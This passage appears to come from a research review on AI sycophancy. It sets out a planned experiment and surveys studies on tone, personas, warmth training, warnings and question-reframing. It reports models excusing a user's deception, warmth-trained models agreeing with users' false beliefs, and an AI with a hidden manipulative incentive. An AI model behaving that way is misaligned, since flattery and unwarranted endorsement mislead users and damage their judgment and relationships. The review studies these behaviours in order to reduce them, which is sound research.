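Before the main experiment, a separate group would rate each reply for warmth, formality, praise and coherence, and say who was at fault according to the reply. The researchers would rewrite any reply in which the warm opening or the praise changed the perceived verdict. They would also need to check that people noticed the warmth, since a single friendly sentence might be too weak to notice.

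In the main experiment, each person would imagine being the user in one of 40 conflicts and read one reply. Reading several would save money, but a plain reply might seem colder after a warm one. The analysis of the eight replies would use this equation:

Y = a + b1·E + b2·W + b3·P + b4·E·W + b5·E·P + b6·W·P + b7·E·W·P

E, W and P stand for endorsement, warmth and praise, each coded as −½ or +½. The most important coefficients are b4 and b5, which measure whether warmth and praise strengthen the effect of endorsement.

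The sample size depends on how small an effect the researchers want to rule out. The table gives the number of people needed across the eight replies for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, if the true effect is zero and the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

| Margin | Main effect of warmth or praise | Interaction with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.4 points | 550 | 2,200 |
| ±0.2 points | 2,200 | 8,800 |

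A margin of 0.4 is reasonable for a first experiment with imagined conflicts, where endorsement changed perceived rightness by about two points. That requires 275 people for each of the eight replies, and 275 in each of the two additional groups would bring the total to 2,750. Groups of this size would give the experiment 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.38 points between the reply without a verdict and the plain endorsing reply. The experiment would be too small to study b7, which shows whether warmth and praise together change the effect of endorsement in a way that neither does alone, because the standard error of b7 is twice that of b4 or b5.

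Perceived rightness would be the primary outcome. Participants would also write to the friend, without being told to explain who was right, and then choose which of two assistants to consult about another conflict. This choice would measure reliance more directly than asking whether they would use the assistant again.

Real conflicts would need a larger experiment. Endorsement changed perceived rightness by only about one point in study 3, so a margin set at a fifth of that effect would be 0.2 points, which requires 8,800 people. Asking participants before the conversation how right they think they were would reduce that number. If those ratings correlated at 0.5 with the later ones, adjusting for them would reduce the variance by a quarter and the number of people to about 6,600. But people who have just rated themselves may be reluctant to change their answer, which could make every kind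 of reply look less influential than it is.

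## Would changing the tone alone reduce the harm?

Changing the tone alone would probably not reduce the harm if the advice stays the same. Rewriting a chatbot's replies in a plainer style should have little effect on how users judge their own conduct. Training or instructing a model to be more or less warm is different, because it can also change the content of its replies.

### Restyling a finished reply

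In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues conclude that "stylistic modifications are unlikely to be effective as interventions". They infer this from study 2a, in which a warm style had no detectable effect on how right participants thought they were or on their intention to repair the relationship. The inference is reasonable for a filter that rewrites replies after the model has generated its advice. The experiment isn't an exact test of such a filter, though, because it added warmth to GPT-4o's usual style, and a developer worried about sycophancy would want to remove some.

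Another experiment with fixed content also gives little reason to expect that a plainer tone would reduce the harm much. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants read the experts' recommendation, made a decision, and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same pre-written arguments with everyone. Its tone was neutral for half of the participants, and for the other half it opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The researchers also varied whether it explained its arguments in terms of the participant's work or hobbies.

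Without these personal explanations, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one, lowering confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale (p = .031). With personal explanations, the published coefficients imply that warmth made the assistant about 4 points more persuasive, so the average effect of warmth with and without explanations was close to zero. Warmth did not detectably change trust or decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget later rejected it.

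The 7-point difference is uncertain, since it was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the replies. The assistant also didn't know what participants had decided and couldn't endorse their decisions, so the experiment tested persuasion in general. Still, if a neutral assistant is at least as persuasive as a warm one, developers can't rely on a neutral tone to make unwarranted endorsement less convincing.

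### Endorsement in measured language

A filter for gushing language would also miss a lot of endorsement. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models Cheng and colleagues tested rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years. The reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". This reply has no compliments or exclamation marks to remove, and a plainer version would still excuse the lie.

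Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this kind of endorsement on a larger scale. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to each in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies on nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups. Soothe covers comfort and emotional validation. Reframe covers offering another interpretation or gently pushing back. Endorse covers agreeing with the user's interpretation of events, agreeing with their moral view of other people, and intensifying the emotion.

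| Change from the reply without a persona, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both the friend and therapist personas were more comforting than the default, but only the friend endorsed users more. The friend's replies agreed with the user's interpretation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's did, and with the user's moral framing 7 points more often. About 19% of all replies amplified the user's emotions, with no reliable difference between the two personas. The friend's additional endorsement therefore came mostly from agreement rather than emotional amplification.

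This evidence comes from annotations of the replies. Chi and colleagues did not measure how a reply affected anyone who had asked for help. Endorsement was also the hardest behaviour to annotate. Two annotators with clinical training agreed closely about Soothe (κ = .80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about Endorse (κ = .40). The language models' Endorse scores matched the average of the two annotators' scores fairly well (.63 and .65). The scores don't show whether the endorsement was unwarranted, since some of the people venting had presumably been treated badly.

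Another 94 adults rated replies to other people's posts. By majority vote, they spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked, even though the questionnaire asked about these behaviours directly. They rated the friend-like and therapist-like replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

These findings support the view that endorsement doesn't depend on effusive language, but they also complicate the case against changing the tone. The friend prompt made the model endorse users more often, even though it only described the model as a close friend of the person who had written the message and contained no instruction to agree.

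### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the link between tone and content more directly. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models (Mistral-Small, Qwen, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama) on the rewritten replies, training them further to produce similar ones.

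The researchers gave the original and warm models questions with verifiable answers. The original models got 4% to 35% of them wrong, depending on the task.

| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, and it rose to 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions.

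To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than that of the originals. Only part of this gap is due to agreement with the user, because the warm models were already about 7 points less accurate when the user expressed no belief. Adding the false belief widened the gap by about 4 points.

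Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the warm models' errors.

Other checks ruled out some simpler explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. When the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt (instructions a model receives before a conversation), the effects were smaller and less consistent. But when users' messages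 included false beliefs, performance still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model.

However, the training changed more than friendliness. The warm replies also contained expressions of empathy and validating language, so the study can't separate warm style from emotional validation. GPT-4o's rewriting may also have altered the content slightly, as it did in study 2a. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, a check that would probably reveal frequent errors but could miss a slight softening of criticism. If the models learned from softened criticism, warm wording was not the only cause. Still, developers who train friendly chatbots on similar data would have the same problem.

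The main tests also used factual questions, which, unlike quarrels, have right answers. The researchers report early evidence that the warm models were more likely to affirm users in personal advice scenarios where they should not have.

### How both findings can be true

Cheng and colleagues tested how warmth affects a reader when the verdict stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues tested how warmth affects the answers that a model gives. Neither result contradicts the other, and making a deployed chatbot warmer could have both kinds of effect. If the interaction between tone and endorsement is negligible, then

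Total effect of a warmer model = b2 + b1·c

Here b2 is the effect of warmth on people who read the same advice, b1 is the effect of endorsement, and c is the increase in the share of replies that endorse the user. Study 2a estimated b1 and b2 but could not estimate c, because the researchers decided in advance which replies would endorse the user.

Study 2a suggests that endorsing users rather than criticizing them raises perceived rightness by about 2 points (b1), while the direct effect of a warmer tone is about 0.1 points and possibly zero (b2). Suppose that a warmer persona makes a model endorse users 13 percentage points more often, the difference that Chi and colleagues found for agreement with the user's interpretation. The change in content would then raise average perceived rightness by 2 × 0.13 = 0.26 points, more than twice the direct effect of tone. The real figure could be smaller,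 since agreeing with someone's interpretation is milder than telling them they did nothing wrong, and b1 compares endorsement with outright criticism. In this example, the 0.26-point increase comes entirely from 13 in every 100 users, who each move by about 2 points.

Making an ordinary chatbot colder may not help as much as making it warmer hurts. Training the models to be colder left Qwen and GPT-4o about as accurate as before, and only the larger Llama model improved. A developer who removes a model's friendliness might get a brusque one that agrees with users just as often.

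A warm tone does not always come with agreement. The therapist persona endorsed users less even though it comforted them more. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that the model's role mattered in a similar way. They tested nine models with and without an invented user profile that included traits such as age, education and personality. Another language model compared the replies.

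Kelley and Riedl varied personal information rather than tone. When the models gave personal advice, the user's profile made them more emotionally validating but less willing to accept the user's framing of the problem. For Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster, validation increased with no detectable change in how often the models accepted the framing. In debates, however, the models became more open to the user's position. In longer debates, tested only with Qwen, the model abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. These results show that emotional validation can increase while agreement falls, stays the same or rises.

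### Acknowledging feelings and still disagreeing

A kind and candid assistant may be a better target than a cold one. In the warmth-training study, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they leave open whether such a model would stay both warm and accurate.

No published user experiment seems to have properly tested a model that is both warm and candid. A good test would have people discuss their own conflicts with such a model, and compare it with a warm endorser and a plain critic. The closest evidence is mixed. In study 2a, criticism reduced moral trust, and a friendly style seemed to restore much of it, but in study 3 people trusted an empathic critic less than an empathic endorser. More encouragingly, readers in the study by Chi and colleagues rated therapist-like replies about as helpful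 as friend-like ones. But those readers were not the people in distress, and may have appreciated the pushback more easily because it was aimed at someone else.

How a chatbot disagrees seems to matter. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared direct and polite styles of chatbot feedback. Most people reacted negatively to the direct version, and several said they felt defensive or wanted to rebel. One felt as if the chatbot "thought I was idiot". Most described the polite version as free of judgment and pressure, although few felt strongly about it either way. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that people gave their objective chatbot low ratings for respect, and Sun and Wang found that compliments made a balanced chatbot seem more genuine.

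Candour without warmth has a drawback, then, but it can still influence people. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that opposed, reinforced or balanced people's opinions. People trusted the opposing chatbot less, but it shifted their opinions more than either of the others. Whether that shift is desirable depends on whether the chatbot is right.

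Discomfort may also fade during a conversation. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 31 people discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, avoided challenging them, or was neutral. The two sycophantic versions made people more confident and less open-minded. Participants felt supported by these versions but found the conversations unproductive. The neutral version was uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking. With so few participants, the study is better evidence of how people experience these conversations than of how large the effects are.

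### Warnings

Developers could also leave the replies unchanged and warn users about them, as some legislative proposals would require. The most direct test is Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on warning labels. A banner about sycophancy made people slightly less keen to return to the chatbot. It also reduced moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11, and people rated the chatbot as slightly less objective. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on these ratings.

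The next table shows the effects on users' judgments about their conflict, in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Banner | Perceived rightness | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It may agree even when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, with a statement of the harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

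None of these effects is significant. But the researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For perceived rightness, the intervals for both warnings about sycophancy include improvements of that size, so a small benefit remains possible, though a large one is very unlikely. In study 3, endorsement raised perceived rightness by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so even a benefit of 0.20 would undo only about a third of the effect.

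More specific warnings can reduce trust much further. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed the manipulative tactics of an AI with a hidden incentive. The interface lowered ratings of the AI's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and of its reliability by 0.78. Sycophancy is a different problem, though, and people may react less strongly to learning that an AI is too agreeable than to learning that it is working against them. Lower trust also doesn't guarantee less influence, as study 2b showed.

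### Changing the content

Replies that endorse the user seldom consider the other person in a conflict, so another possible remedy is for the chatbot to ask how that person might see it. In their discussion of warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues propose replies that include several perspectives, and an interview style in which the model asks questions before validating anything. They did not test either idea, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether such prompts make users of a sycophantic chatbot more willing to apologise.

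Some evidence suggests that simple changes can make the models themselves less sycophantic. Stanford reports that having a model begin its output with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy increased with how certain users sounded. Converting a statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In the quarrel about the house move, the chatbot would turn "I was right to cancel" into "Was I right to cancel?" before answering.

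These methods are meant to change what the model tells the user, and they don't require a colder tone. But the evidence for them concerns models' replies. Researchers still need to find out whether people who receive those replies judge themselves more fairly, and whether they keep using the chatbot.
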